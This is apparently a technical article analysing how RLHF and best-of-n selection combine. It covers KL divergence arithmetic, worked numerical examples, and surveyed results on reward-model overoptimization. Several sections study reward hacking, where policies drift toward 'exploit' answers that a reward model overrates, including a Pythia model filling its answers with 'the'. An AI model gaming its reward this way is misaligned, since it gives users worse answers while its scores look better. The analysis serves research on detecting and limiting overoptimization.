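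Resets did not help every model. As scored by the gold model, a Pythia model with one billion parameters beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets, compared with 62.2% for ordinary training with a well-tuned β. For a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the figures were 82.0% and 82.5%. The experiment shows that two procedures with the same optimum can produce policies of different quality, because finite training takes them along different paths. It does not test best-of-n on top of RLHF, since it involves two or more training stages and no selection.

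### Repeated best-of-n

Best-of-n steps also combine into one step if they use the same score. The highest of m independent ranks is below $u$ with probability $u^m$, so the highest of n such maxima is below $u$ with probability $u^{mn}$. Best-of-n on top of best-of-m is therefore best-of-nm from the original policy. This calculation extends Sessa and colleagues' rule for two equal steps.

Best-of-16 on top of best-of-16 is best-of-256, which costs 4.55 nats by the formula, while the two steps cost 3.67 nats if counted separately. Subtracting the separate formulas from the combined one gives a simple cross term:

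$$C=\left(1-\frac1n\right)\left(1-\frac1m\right).$$

The cross term stays below one nat however large n and m become. For tilts of a normally distributed reward, it grows without limit as the two tilts become stronger. The difference arises because best-of-n implicitly uses the logarithm of the rank as its reward. After a first round of best-of-16, the average log rank is already −1/16, and it cannot rise above zero, so a second round can raise it by at most 1/16.

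Many small steps can still produce a large total divergence. Each round of best-of-2 diverges from the previous policy by 0.19 nats, so the divergences of ten successive rounds sum to 1.93 nats. But the ten rounds together are equivalent to best-of-1,024, which diverges from the original policy by 5.93 nats. Sessa and colleagues rely on this kind of growth in the iterative version of BOND. Training with a large n takes a lot of compute and is very sensitive to errors in the estimated ranks, so they train the policy to imitate a small best-of-n step from an "anchor" policy, move the anchor to the new policy and repeat. The effective n keeps growing for as long as training continues, and they don't have to choose a large n in advance.

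*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeating exact best-of-n steps, with no correction toward $\pi_0$, makes the policy converge to an equilibrium of a game in which each player tries to outscore the other with no KL penalty. The policy then gives only the highest-scoring answers that $\pi_0$ can produce. If those answers have a combined probability $p$ under $\pi_0$, the total divergence rises to $\log(1/p)$. To keep a penalty in the limit, each round has to multiply the policy's probabilities by a fixed power of $\pi_0$'s and renormalize, which best-of-n at deployment does not do.

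### A worked example: RLHF followed by best-of-16

The usual stack tilts by raw reward and then selects by rank, and neither composition rule covers this mixture. With normally distributed rewards, nearly every quantity again has an explicit formula. The figures below are calculated assuming that the reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under $\pi_0$, that RLHF reaches the exact tilt at β = 0.5, that answers do not repeat, and that the same reward model picks the best of 16.

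RLHF shifts the average reward to 2 and costs 2.00 nats. Selection raises the average by a further 1.77, the expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws, and costs 1.84 nats. The cross term is 1.77 divided by 0.5, or 3.53 nats, so the total is

$$2.00+1.84+3.53=7.37\text{ nats}.$$

Adding the familiar divergence figures for the two steps gives 3.84 nats, a little over half of the true 7.37. Reaching 7.37 nats in a single best-of-n step from $\pi_0$ would take n ≈ 4,300. After tuning, it takes only 16 samples per prompt.

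Under the one-step hypothesis, the stack should match a single tilt or a single best-of-n step at this divergence. The next table compares the three distributions, with rewards measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's mean.

| Policy, each at 7.37 nats from $\pi_0$ | Average reward | Answers scoring below 3 | Answers scoring above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tilt (β ≈ 0.26) | 3.84 | 20% | 12% |
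| Tilt at β = 0.5, then best-of-16 | 3.77 | 6% | 2% |
| Single best-of-n (n ≈ 4,300) | 3.64 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The hypothesis holds up well for average reward. The stack achieves 98% of the highest average possible at this divergence, compared with 95% for best-of-4,300 alone, so a developer interested only in the average proxy score could treat the single tilt, the stack and best-of-4,300 as much the same. But the three differ widely in how often they produce very high scores. The single tilt gives an answer scoring above 5 about once in eight attempts, the stack once in 47 and best-of-4,300 once in about 800. If a reward model makes its worst mistakes on extreme scores, those mistakes will affect the three policies at different rates, even though their KL divergence is the same and their average rewards are similar.

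The stack falls between the two single-step policies because it contains one step of each kind. Its multiplier relative to $\pi_0$ is proportional to

$$\exp(r/\beta)\,F_1(r)^{n-1},$$

where $F_1(r)$ is the probability that the tuned policy scores no higher than $r$. This is a single tilt in $r$ only if $\log F_1$ is a straight line, the same condition under which best-of-n by itself is a tilt in raw reward.

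In that special case, every version of the one-step hypothesis is true. If the scores under $\pi_0$ lie below a ceiling at distances that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, their standard deviation is also 1, as in the normal example. The tilt at β = 0.5 then has exactly the same effect as best-of-3. Applying best-of-16 on top of it gives best-of-48, which is itself a tilt at β ≈ 0.021.

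The total divergence from $\pi_0$ is only 2.89 nats, compared with 7.37 nats in the normal example, which had the same β, n and spread of rewards. Near a ceiling, neither step can raise the reward by much, so RLHF adds just 0.43 nats and the cross term adds 0.63. β and n therefore do not determine the total divergence, even when training is perfect. A developer also has to know how the rewards are distributed, or measure the divergence directly.

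### Adding square roots

For the normal example, adding the square roots of the divergences is a better rule of thumb than adding the divergences themselves. RLHF contributes $\sqrt{2.00}\approx1.41$ and selection $\sqrt{1.84}\approx1.35$, for a sum of 2.77, while the square root of the true total is 2.71. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, make the same kind of assumption about repeated rounds of RLHF, but they leave open how well it holds in practice.

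The rule works because a tilt of a normally distributed reward shifts the mean by $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Successive shifts simply add, so the square roots of two tilts' divergences add exactly. Best-of-16 shifts the mean slightly less than a tilt with the same divergence, which is why the rule slightly overestimates the total here. It remains accurate across a range of settings:

| β | n | RLHF | Selection | Cross term | Total | √Total | Sum of √KL |
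|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 0.50 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 4.10 | 2.03 | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.64 | 2.06 | 4.70 | 2.17 | 2.21 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 2.00 | 1.84 | 3.53 | 7.37 | 2.71 | 2.77 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 2.00 | 3.17 | 4.69 | 9.86 | 3.14 | 3.20 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 8.00 | 1.84 | 7.06 | 16.90 | 4.11 | 4.18 |

The third to sixth columns are in nats. In every row, the sum of square roots is within about 2% of the correct value, while the plain sum of divergences is 40% to 50% too low.

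Outside the normal case, the rule can be inaccurate. For best-of-16 on top of best-of-16, the square roots of the two divergences add up to 2.71, but the square root of the true total is 2.13. Squaring 2.71 gives 7.3 nats instead of 4.55, a larger error than adding the divergences directly would give. In the example with a ceiling, the square roots add up to 2.01, and the square root of the true total is 1.70.

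Averaging over prompts also makes the rule less accurate. Suppose that rewards are normal on every prompt but have a standard deviation of 0.5 on half of them and 1.5 on the rest. At β = 0.5, the divergence from RLHF is 0.5 nats on the first half and 4.5 on the second, while the divergence from best-of-16 is the same on all prompts. The square roots of the two average divergences add up to 2.94, whereas the square root of the true average total is 2.80. The approximation is still usable, but it is less close than the figures for a single prompt suggest.

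### Where the reduction to one step fails

The square roots of the two divergences most obviously fail to add when the selection score differs from the RLHF reward. Suppose the two scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, still with β = 0.5 and n = 16. Selection then raises the RLHF reward by only 1.77ρ, so the total divergence becomes $3.84+3.53\rho$ nats. This is 5.60 nats at ρ = 0.5 and the plain sum of the two divergences at ρ = 0. The square roots behave like the lengths of two arrows, which add when the arrows point the same way (ρ = 1), while the squared lengths add when the arrows are at a right angle (ρ = 0). Selection brings the policy back toward $\pi_0$ only if ρ is below about −0.52.

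The relevant correlation is between the two reward models' scores on answers from the tuned policy. The models may give high scores to the same answers from the reference model and still rank the narrower set that remains after tuning differently. In real systems, this correlation could differ from the one on the original preference data, and the algebra does not predict it.

When there are few distinct answers, the formula for selection can overestimate the divergence. In the earlier case, the top-scored answer has probability 0.001 under $\pi_0$ and 0.1 under $\pi_1$. With 1,000 candidates, selection almost always returns that answer, so the second term of the split is its log-ratio, $\log 100\approx4.61$ nats. Selection itself adds $\log 10\approx2.30$ nats, for a total of 6.91. The formula would instead give 5.91 nats for selection, raising the estimated total to 10.5. The composition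 rule for best-of-n remains valid when answers repeat, but its formula for the cross term does not, because that formula uses divergences calculated by assuming that answers never repeat.

Once selection almost always returns the same answer, a single tilt with a small enough β would return that answer too, as would a single best-of-n step with a large enough n. The one-step hypothesis is then trivially true, as it was in the two-answer example.

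Finally, if RL training does not reach the tilt, the exact split still holds, but the cross term may no longer equal the gain in reward divided by β. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the log-ratio between any policy and its reference defines an "implicit reward", the reward for which that policy would be the exact optimum. The cross term always equals the gain in this implicit reward divided by β. If a developer stops training early, the implicit reward may differ much less between good and bad answers than the reward model's scores do, so the formula based on the scores would overstate the cross term.

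Training can also change the policy in ways unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues note that such changes increase the KL divergence without raising either the proxy or the true reward. Suppose that, in the worked example, training also shifts an unrelated feature of the answers by two standard deviations. RLHF's contribution to the divergence doubles to 4 nats, but the cross term remains 3.53 because selection does not depend on the feature. The total is 9.37 nats, whereas the square-root rule would predict 11.3 because it treats all of the movement as movement toward higher reward.

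At the exact optimum, each token's log-ratio reflects how much that token improves the prospects of the whole answer under the reward model. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a partly trained policy's log-ratios need not fit together in this way, so they may not define a consistent implicit reward from one token to the next. The policy's log-ratios and the reward model's scores are therefore not interchangeable. For a real stacked system, the average log-ratio over the winning answers is the more reliable guide to total divergence, because it doesn't assume anything about how close training came to the optimum.

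## What theory predicts for true reward

Total divergence measures how far the stacked policy has moved from $\pi_0$, not whether its answers are better. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, best-of-n selection after RLHF always raises true reward, even when both steps use the same reward model. With other kinds of error, selection can stop raising true reward or even lower it, and RLHF can make this happen at a much smaller n.

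### Independent normal errors

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, $r=v+e$, where $v$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed under $\pi_0$. As in the earlier worked example, $r$ has mean 0 and variance 1, β is 0.5 and n is 16. True reward and error each account for half the variance of $r$.

RLHF raises the average proxy reward by 2. Because $v$ and $e$ contribute equally to the variance, the average of each rises by 1. They remain independent among the tuned policy's answers, with the same spread as before. Selection with the same reward model then raises the proxy by another 1.77, again split equally between $v$ and $e$, so true reward rises by 0.88 in this step and by 1.88 in total.

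Now suppose that selection uses a second reward model, equally accurate but with independent errors. Selection raises that model's score by 1.77, and half of this is again true reward. The total gain in true reward is therefore the same, but the errors and the divergence are not:

| | Same reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Error of the RLHF reward model | 1.88 | 1.00 |
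| Error of the second reward model | – | 0.88 |
| Total KL divergence from $\pi_0$ (nats) | 7.37 | 5.60 |

Reusing the reward model pushes a single error 2.7 standard deviations above its average under $\pi_0$, and only about one in 260 of the reference policy's answers exceeds that level. With separate models, the two errors rise by 1.4 and 1.2 standard deviations. The difference in divergence comes from the cross term, which is half as large with separate models because their scores have a correlation of 0.5. A single tilt toward the first reward model would raise true reward by only 1.67 at 5.60 nats.

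If the normal model is exactly right, the only downside of reuse is the added divergence. But human comparisons include few answers with an error of 2.7 standard deviations, so there is little evidence that the model holds for errors that large.

This model also never predicts a fall in true reward. Answers with proxy score $r$ have an average true reward of $r/2$, so any increase in the average proxy score raises the average true reward by half as much. Changing the share of the variance that comes from error changes the slope, but the relationship stays linear.

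### The curve from proxy to true reward

More generally, let $m(r)$ be the average true reward of the reference policy's answers that score $r$. An exact tilt reweights answers only by their scores, and so does best-of-n with the same reward model if it breaks ties at random, so neither step changes $m$. The average true reward of the stacked policy is therefore the average of $m$ over the scores of the answers it returns.

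This is why the three policies compared earlier at 7.37 nats can differ in quality. Suppose $m(r)=r/2$ up to a score of 5, but any answer scoring above 5 has a true reward of 0. The single tilt then has an average true reward of 1.58. The stack and best-of-4,300 each average about 1.8, because they produce scores above 5 much less often.

If $m$ rises and then falls, tuning also changes the effect of selection. Selection from $\pi_0$ may move answers up the rising part of the curve, but once tuning has brought typical answers to the peak, the same selection moves them down the falling part. Whether real reward models have such a peak depends on their errors. In theory, a peak could arise from errors with heavy tails or from errors that depend on quality.

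### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under $\pi_0$, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from $\pi_0$. If true reward is light-tailed, such policies achieve no more true reward on average than $\pi_0$ in the limit of zero divergence.

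The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of scores above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$ without changing the relative probabilities of other answers. Suppose that the probability of scoring above $t$ under $\pi_0$ is $t^{-3}$, and that a policy raises the probability of scores above one million to 1 in 100,000. Its average proxy reward rises by about 15, but its divergence from $\pi_0$ is only 0.0003 nats. If the proxy reward under $\pi_0$ were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

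Strictly, the RLHF objective then has no maximum, and the exponential tilt does not exist. A real model has finitely many possible answers, so a maximum exists, but a few extreme scores can still dominate it. Kwa and colleagues showed this with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They treated a reward model's score as true reward and added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often an answer contained the word "the". PPO adjusted the KL penalty during training to hold the divergence near a target, yet the proxy reward passed one billion as the model filled its answers with "the". They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

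For light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward, they prove the opposite, that true reward grows without bound as β goes to zero if it has no upper limit. Independence is crucial because the exponential of a sum is a product, so the tilt acts on independent true reward and error separately, and favoring larger errors never lowers true reward.

Best-of-n cannot use the same loophole as a KL-penalized policy, because it multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier blog post on the result, recommends such a cap where the KL penalty fails, but the cap loosens as n grows. Kwa and colleagues also study policies that return only answers above a proxy threshold, which resembles selection from the top $1/n$. They prove that if the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true reward,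 the average true reward falls back to its starting level as the threshold rises.

A simulation of best-of-n used n up to 65,536, with 100 trials at each setting. True reward had twice the standard deviation of the error, except in one case where the error's variance was infinite. With normal errors, true reward rose steadily with n. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose and then began to fall at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations, and in the sixth it peaked near the top of the tested range of n. With the infinite-variance error, selection never produced a significant gain in true reward.

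Kwa and colleagues do not analyze KL-regularized training and best-of-n together, so how the two interact under heavy tails is an inference. Call an answer an exploit if the reward model scores it far above its true quality. Suppose that $\pi_0$ produces a very high-scoring exploit once in a million answers and that training raises this to once in a hundred. This adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence, which is small enough that the KL penalty allows it and a developer would hardly notice it on a training chart. Best-of-16 then returns an exploit whenever at least one of its 16 candidates is one, which happens 15% of the time. With n = 64, it happens 47% of the time.

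Current reward models may not have tails heavy enough for this. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from Llama 2 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found an approximately normal distribution. Since Meta had already tuned that chat model with RLHF, the test is closer to sampling from $\pi_1$ than from $\pi_0$. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 in average reward while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence, a very small gain for that much divergence. But they could search only a tiny part of the space, and a light-tailed proxy suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

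### Errors that depend on quality

Light tails do not guarantee that true reward keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is correct on average at every level of true reward, and neither true reward nor the error is heavy-tailed.

But the highest proxy scores come mostly from mediocre answers with a large error. By direct calculation, answers with a proxy score of 2 have an average true reward of 0.87, while those with a score of 4 average only 0.29. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. The calculation gives a limit of 1 instead, because even among mediocre answers, the better ones need a smaller error to reach a given score. Their conclusion still holds, because the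 average true reward stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were independent.

They suspect that dependence of this kind explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true reward fall under optimization even though reward models look light-tailed. Features that inflate an answer's score may also make it worse. They acknowledge that the reward models in that study may instead have had heavier tails. A commenter on the earlier blog post expects the heavy-tail result to extend to best-of-n if the error is independent of true reward, but calls that assumption "pretty unrealistic".

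### Coverage and the choice of n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, do without assumptions about the shape of the errors. They use two quantities, both of which depend on the policy $\pi$ that supplies the candidates. One is the reward model's mean squared error on that policy's answers:

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-v(y))^2\big].$$

The other is coverage, which compares $\pi$ with a better policy $q$ that the system is trying to match:

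$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

A small $C$ means good coverage. If good answers have a total probability of 2% under $\pi$, and $q$ produces only those answers, in the same proportions, then $C$ is 50.

No selection method that only samples from $\pi$ and scores the results can guarantee to come closer to $q$ than about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ in average true reward. For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most, up to constants and a logarithmic factor,

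$$\frac{R\,C}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and n is sufficiently large compared with $C$. The first term shrinks as n grows because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n can multiply the probability of badly scored answers by up to n, and so multiply the mean squared error by up to n.

Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in 400 by a full point and is otherwise exact. Its root mean squared error is only 0.05, but if the overrated answers have the highest scores, best-of-400 returns one of them about 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss is of order $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, so a tighter proof could not remove the growth with n. A developer usually cannot tell in advance at what n this loss outweighs the gain, and that n varies by prompt.

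Even the best n leaves a shortfall of about $(R\,C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. When $C$ and $R$ are near 1 and ε is 0.01, this is about 0.05, while the theoretical limit is 0.01. Best-of-n does better if no answer is more than a fixed number of times likelier under $q$ than under $\pi$. With that number in place of $C$, a well-chosen n matches the limit up to a logarithmic factor. This stricter condition holds with the same $C$ on problems where every answer is right or wrong and $q$ gives only right answers. For open-ended text, the largest ratio of $q$ to $\pi$ can be far greater than the average.

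Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on χ² divergence. That divergence is the average squared deviation of the probability ratio from 1, up to a constant factor, so it grows quickly when a policy favors rare answers. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by

$$\max\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right),$$

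where λ makes the probabilities sum to one and β here weights the χ² penalty. The multiplier grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it never exceeds 11, whereas an exponential tilt at the same β can multiply a rare top-scored answer's probability by up to about 22,000.

The algorithm draws n answers and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a batch of candidates, accepting each with probability proportional to its multiplier. It outputs the first one it accepts, or a fresh sample if it accepts none. At the right β, the shortfall is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which matches the theoretical limit. For a fixed β, this guarantee holds for any sufficiently large n, so performance may still decline as n grows, but not below the guaranteed level. According to earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite,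 the KL-regularized optimum lacks such a guarantee at any β, so neither step of the usual stack has one.

They tested the method with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and four reward models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, best-of-8,192 with the weakest reward model was 5.6% less accurate than a single sample, while the new method was 0.9% more accurate. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the new method 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The researchers also reported results at the best β for their method but kept n fixed for best-of-n. The tests support the predicted fall at large n for weak reward models more clearly than a general advantage for the new method.

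### When the candidates come from the tuned policy

Huang and colleagues note that the sampling policy may come from RLHF. Their theorems therefore apply to best-of-n sampling from an RLHF-tuned policy, but only if $C$ and ε describe that policy's answers. They do not examine how tuning changes $C$ and ε, so what follows is an inference.

Consider a prompt with three kinds of answer, and a policy tuned to the exact tilt at β = 0.25:

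| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward | Probability under $\pi_0$ | Probability under $\pi_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 97.95% | 45.9% |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 2% | 51.2% |
| Exploit | 0 | 1.2 | 0.05% | 2.8% |

Tuning is a great success by itself, since it raises the share of good answers from 2% to 51%. But it also makes exploits 57 times more common. Best-of-n with the same reward model then returns a good answer this often:

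| n | Candidates from $\pi_0$ | Candidates from $\pi_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 51% |
| 4 | 8% | 85% |
| 16 | 27% | 63% |
| 64 | 70% | 16% |
| 256 | 87% | 0.1% |

Sampling from the reference policy works best at an n of about 184, which gives a good answer 89% of the time. Sampling from the tuned policy works best at an n of 4, which gives a good answer 85% of the time. Combining RLHF with best-of-n therefore takes far fewer samples, but its best result is slightly worse. A developer who kept an n that worked well before tuning would get almost nothing but exploits.

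The two quantities from Huang and colleagues explain the change. Tuning improves coverage, cutting $C$ from 50 to about 2. It also raises the mean squared error from 0.0007 to 0.041. The theoretical limit depends on their product, which grows by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1.2-1}{\beta}\right)=\exp(0.8)\approx2.2.$$

The sign of the exponent depends on whether exploits outscore good answers. If exploits scored 0.8, the product would shrink instead, and selection would return an exploit only when no good answer was available. Tuning helps later selection when it mainly raises the probability of good answers, but makes the decline start earlier when it raises the probability of exploits more.

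Using separate reward models for RLHF and selection helps much more here than in the normal model. Suppose selection uses a second reward model that scores the first one's exploits as ordinary. The second model has its own exploits, which are equally rare under $\pi_0$, and the first model scores them as ordinary. RLHF then doesn't make those exploits more likely, and best-of-16 from $\pi_1$ returns a good answer more than 99% of the time, compared with 63% when both steps use the same model. Reward models trained on similar data are likely to share some exploits, so the real success rate should lie between these figures.

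### Soft selection

Soft best-of-n, in which a larger λ makes the choice more random, does not always return an exploit that is among its candidates. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound its shortfall from the best possible average true reward by

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\lambda}\left(\sqrt{C_r}+\sqrt{C_v}\right)+2R\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\tfrac{C_r-1}{n}\right)}+\lambda\log C_v.$$

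$C_v$ is one divided by the probability that the sampling policy gives an answer with the highest true reward, and $C_r$ is the same for the proxy. The quantity $\varepsilon_\lambda$ averages the squared errors, giving large errors more weight as λ falls. It approaches the ordinary mean squared error for large λ and the largest squared error as λ goes to zero, which is ordinary best-of-n. A larger λ therefore reduces the harm from extreme errors but adds the last term, which is the loss from selecting less strictly.

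In the example, with λ = 0.125 and enough candidates from $\pi_0$, the share of good answers levels off at 88% under soft selection, while under ordinary best-of-n it falls toward zero. With candidates from $\pi_1$, soft selection levels off at 78%, because both steps tilt toward the same score and each makes exploits more common relative to good answers.

Aminian and colleagues also tested soft selection on answers from a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to prompts from Attaq, a dataset for finding unsafe behavior. Another language model judged the quality of the answers. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and smoothing reduced the fall. This agrees with the theory, although a language model's judgments are only a stand-in for true reward.

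Their bound for ordinary best-of-n stays finite as n grows, unlike the bound from Huang and colleagues. But it depends on the worst error anywhere, so it is often too loose to be informative. In the three-answer example with candidates from $\pi_0$, the bound exceeds 60 for large n, although the shortfall can never exceed 1.

Tuning can also tighten the bound on the shortfall without reducing the shortfall itself. Aminian and colleagues point out that the sampling policy's quality matters under both the true and the proxy reward. In the example, RLHF makes the top answers under each reward more likely, which reduces $C_v$ and $C_r$ and tightens the bound to about 9. But at n = 64, tuning cuts the share of good answers from 70% to 16%.

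### A different verdict for win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute how far the criticism of best-of-n applies in practice. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons and judge systems by how often people prefer their answers, so Sriraman and Block study win rate instead of average true reward. Win rate is the probability that the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the sampling policy, with ties counting as half a win.

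They also replace mean squared error with the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, which measures how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two sampled answers is better. Like best-of-n, this error depends only on the order of the answers, whereas the mean squared error also changes if every score doubles or rises by a constant. In the normal example, tuning raises the mean squared error from 0.5 to 1.5 only because the average error rises by 1. That rise is nearly the same as adding a constant to every score, and it does not harm selection.

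In place of $C$, they use

$$\mathcal{E}_M=\sum_y \max\big(q(y)-M\pi(y),\,0\big),$$

the part of the better policy's probability that exceeds $M$ times the sampling policy's. The win-rate shortfall of best-of-n is then at most, up to a constant,

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})+\mathcal{E}_{M},\qquad M=\frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}.$$

They prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no method that only samples and scores responses can guarantee a better result than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. They also construct cases where the χ²-regularized policy, even at its best β, has a worse win rate than their own method by an arbitrarily large factor.

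The two sets of theorems do not contradict each other, as Sriraman and Block acknowledge. Best-of-n does badly on average reward in cases involving rare answers with high true reward, and these answers barely affect win rate. Which result is more relevant therefore depends on how serious a failure would be. Win rate is a natural target for a writing assistant whose answers vary in appeal. But it counts a disastrous answer the same as a slightly worse one, so a high win rate would offer little reassurance if a few exploits could cause serious harm.

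They agree with Huang and colleagues that a large n is dangerous, since the first term of their own bound also grows with n. They suggest instead drawing N answers and returning a random one from the best-scoring fraction $1/M$. This raises any answer's probability by at most a factor of about $M$, however large N becomes. The shortfall is at most $\mathcal{E}_M+M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+1/N$, up to a constant, so drawing more answers no longer increases the risk. Developers still have to choose $M$, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where n can be kept moderate.

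That choice again depends on the sampling policy. In the three-answer example, tuning raises the pairwise error from 0.05% to 4.2%. With $M=50$, the best-scoring 2% of answers from $\pi_0$ are 97.5% good. After tuning, exploits make up 2.8% of the answers from $\pi_1$, so the best-scoring 2% are all exploits. With $M=4$, the method returns a good answer from $\pi_1$ 89% of the time for any large $N$. A limit on selection that is safe for the reference policy can therefore fail completely after RLHF, even with the same reward model and selection rule.

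## Controlled experiments on overoptimization

In experiments that use a larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters, true reward rises and then falls as optimization increases, both under RLHF alone and under best-of-n alone. None of the experiments below varies the KL coefficient and n together, so where true reward peaks when the two methods are combined remains an open question.

### A gold model in place of people

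Gao and colleagues ran the founding study with OpenAI's GPT-3 models, in the same setting as InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold model. The team created 100,000 synthetic comparisons by generating pairs of answers to the same prompt and always labeling the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

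They then optimized against the proxies with PPO and with best-of-n. All but one set of PPO runs had no KL penalty. Best-of-n used up to 60,000 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10 nats under the usual formula. They started both methods from a model they had fine-tuned only on human demonstrations, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters.

An example from the study shows both the method and its main weakness. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the selected answer was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole sentence above the correct answer, a sponge.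 Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup cannot capture a mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that a gold model may miss some of the proxy's mistakes because reward models may make the same errors.

### The two fitted laws

Averaged over many prompts, gold scores followed much smoother curves. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$ as the distance from the starting model, the team fitted

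$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The fitted coefficients $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ describe how quickly the gains fade. They are unrelated to the KL coefficient β, which a developer chooses.

Both curves have a single peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}/(2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}})$, and the gold score returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The RL curve peaks at $d=\exp(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}-1)$. It declines more slowly than the best-of-n curve, and the gold score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

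The evidence for the best-of-n law is unusually good because the team chose its form after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the law then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL law is less certain. Its slope is infinite at $d=0$, so it probably fails near the starting model, although the alternatives the team tried fitted or extrapolated worse. The team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score under either method, though the score eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$.

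Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. They associate the gap between the slope of the proxy score and α with independent noise. In the previous section's normal model, such noise slows the rise in true reward but never reverses it, so it doesn't explain the downturn. They expect the downturn to come mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, because a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds for those answers.

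Larger proxy reward models delayed the decline. For RL, the same $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ worked for every reward model size, while $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ fell smoothly as size increased. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

A larger, better starting policy did not overoptimize sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy was a better starting point because of its size and pretraining. The result can't be assumed to apply to a tuned policy, which is better partly because training has already pushed it toward the proxy.

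### Two ways to measure optimization

RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given level of optimization or overoptimization. For PPO without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows only as $\log n$. In a later replication, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues report that some of their PPO runs passed 150 nats, while best-of-12,500 reached only 8.4, although they calculated the two figures differently.

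If PPO had reached the exponential tilt, it would have scored at least as high as best-of-n on the proxy at the same KL divergence. But training without a KL penalty isn't designed to produce a tilt, and much of the policy's change may have had little to do with reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

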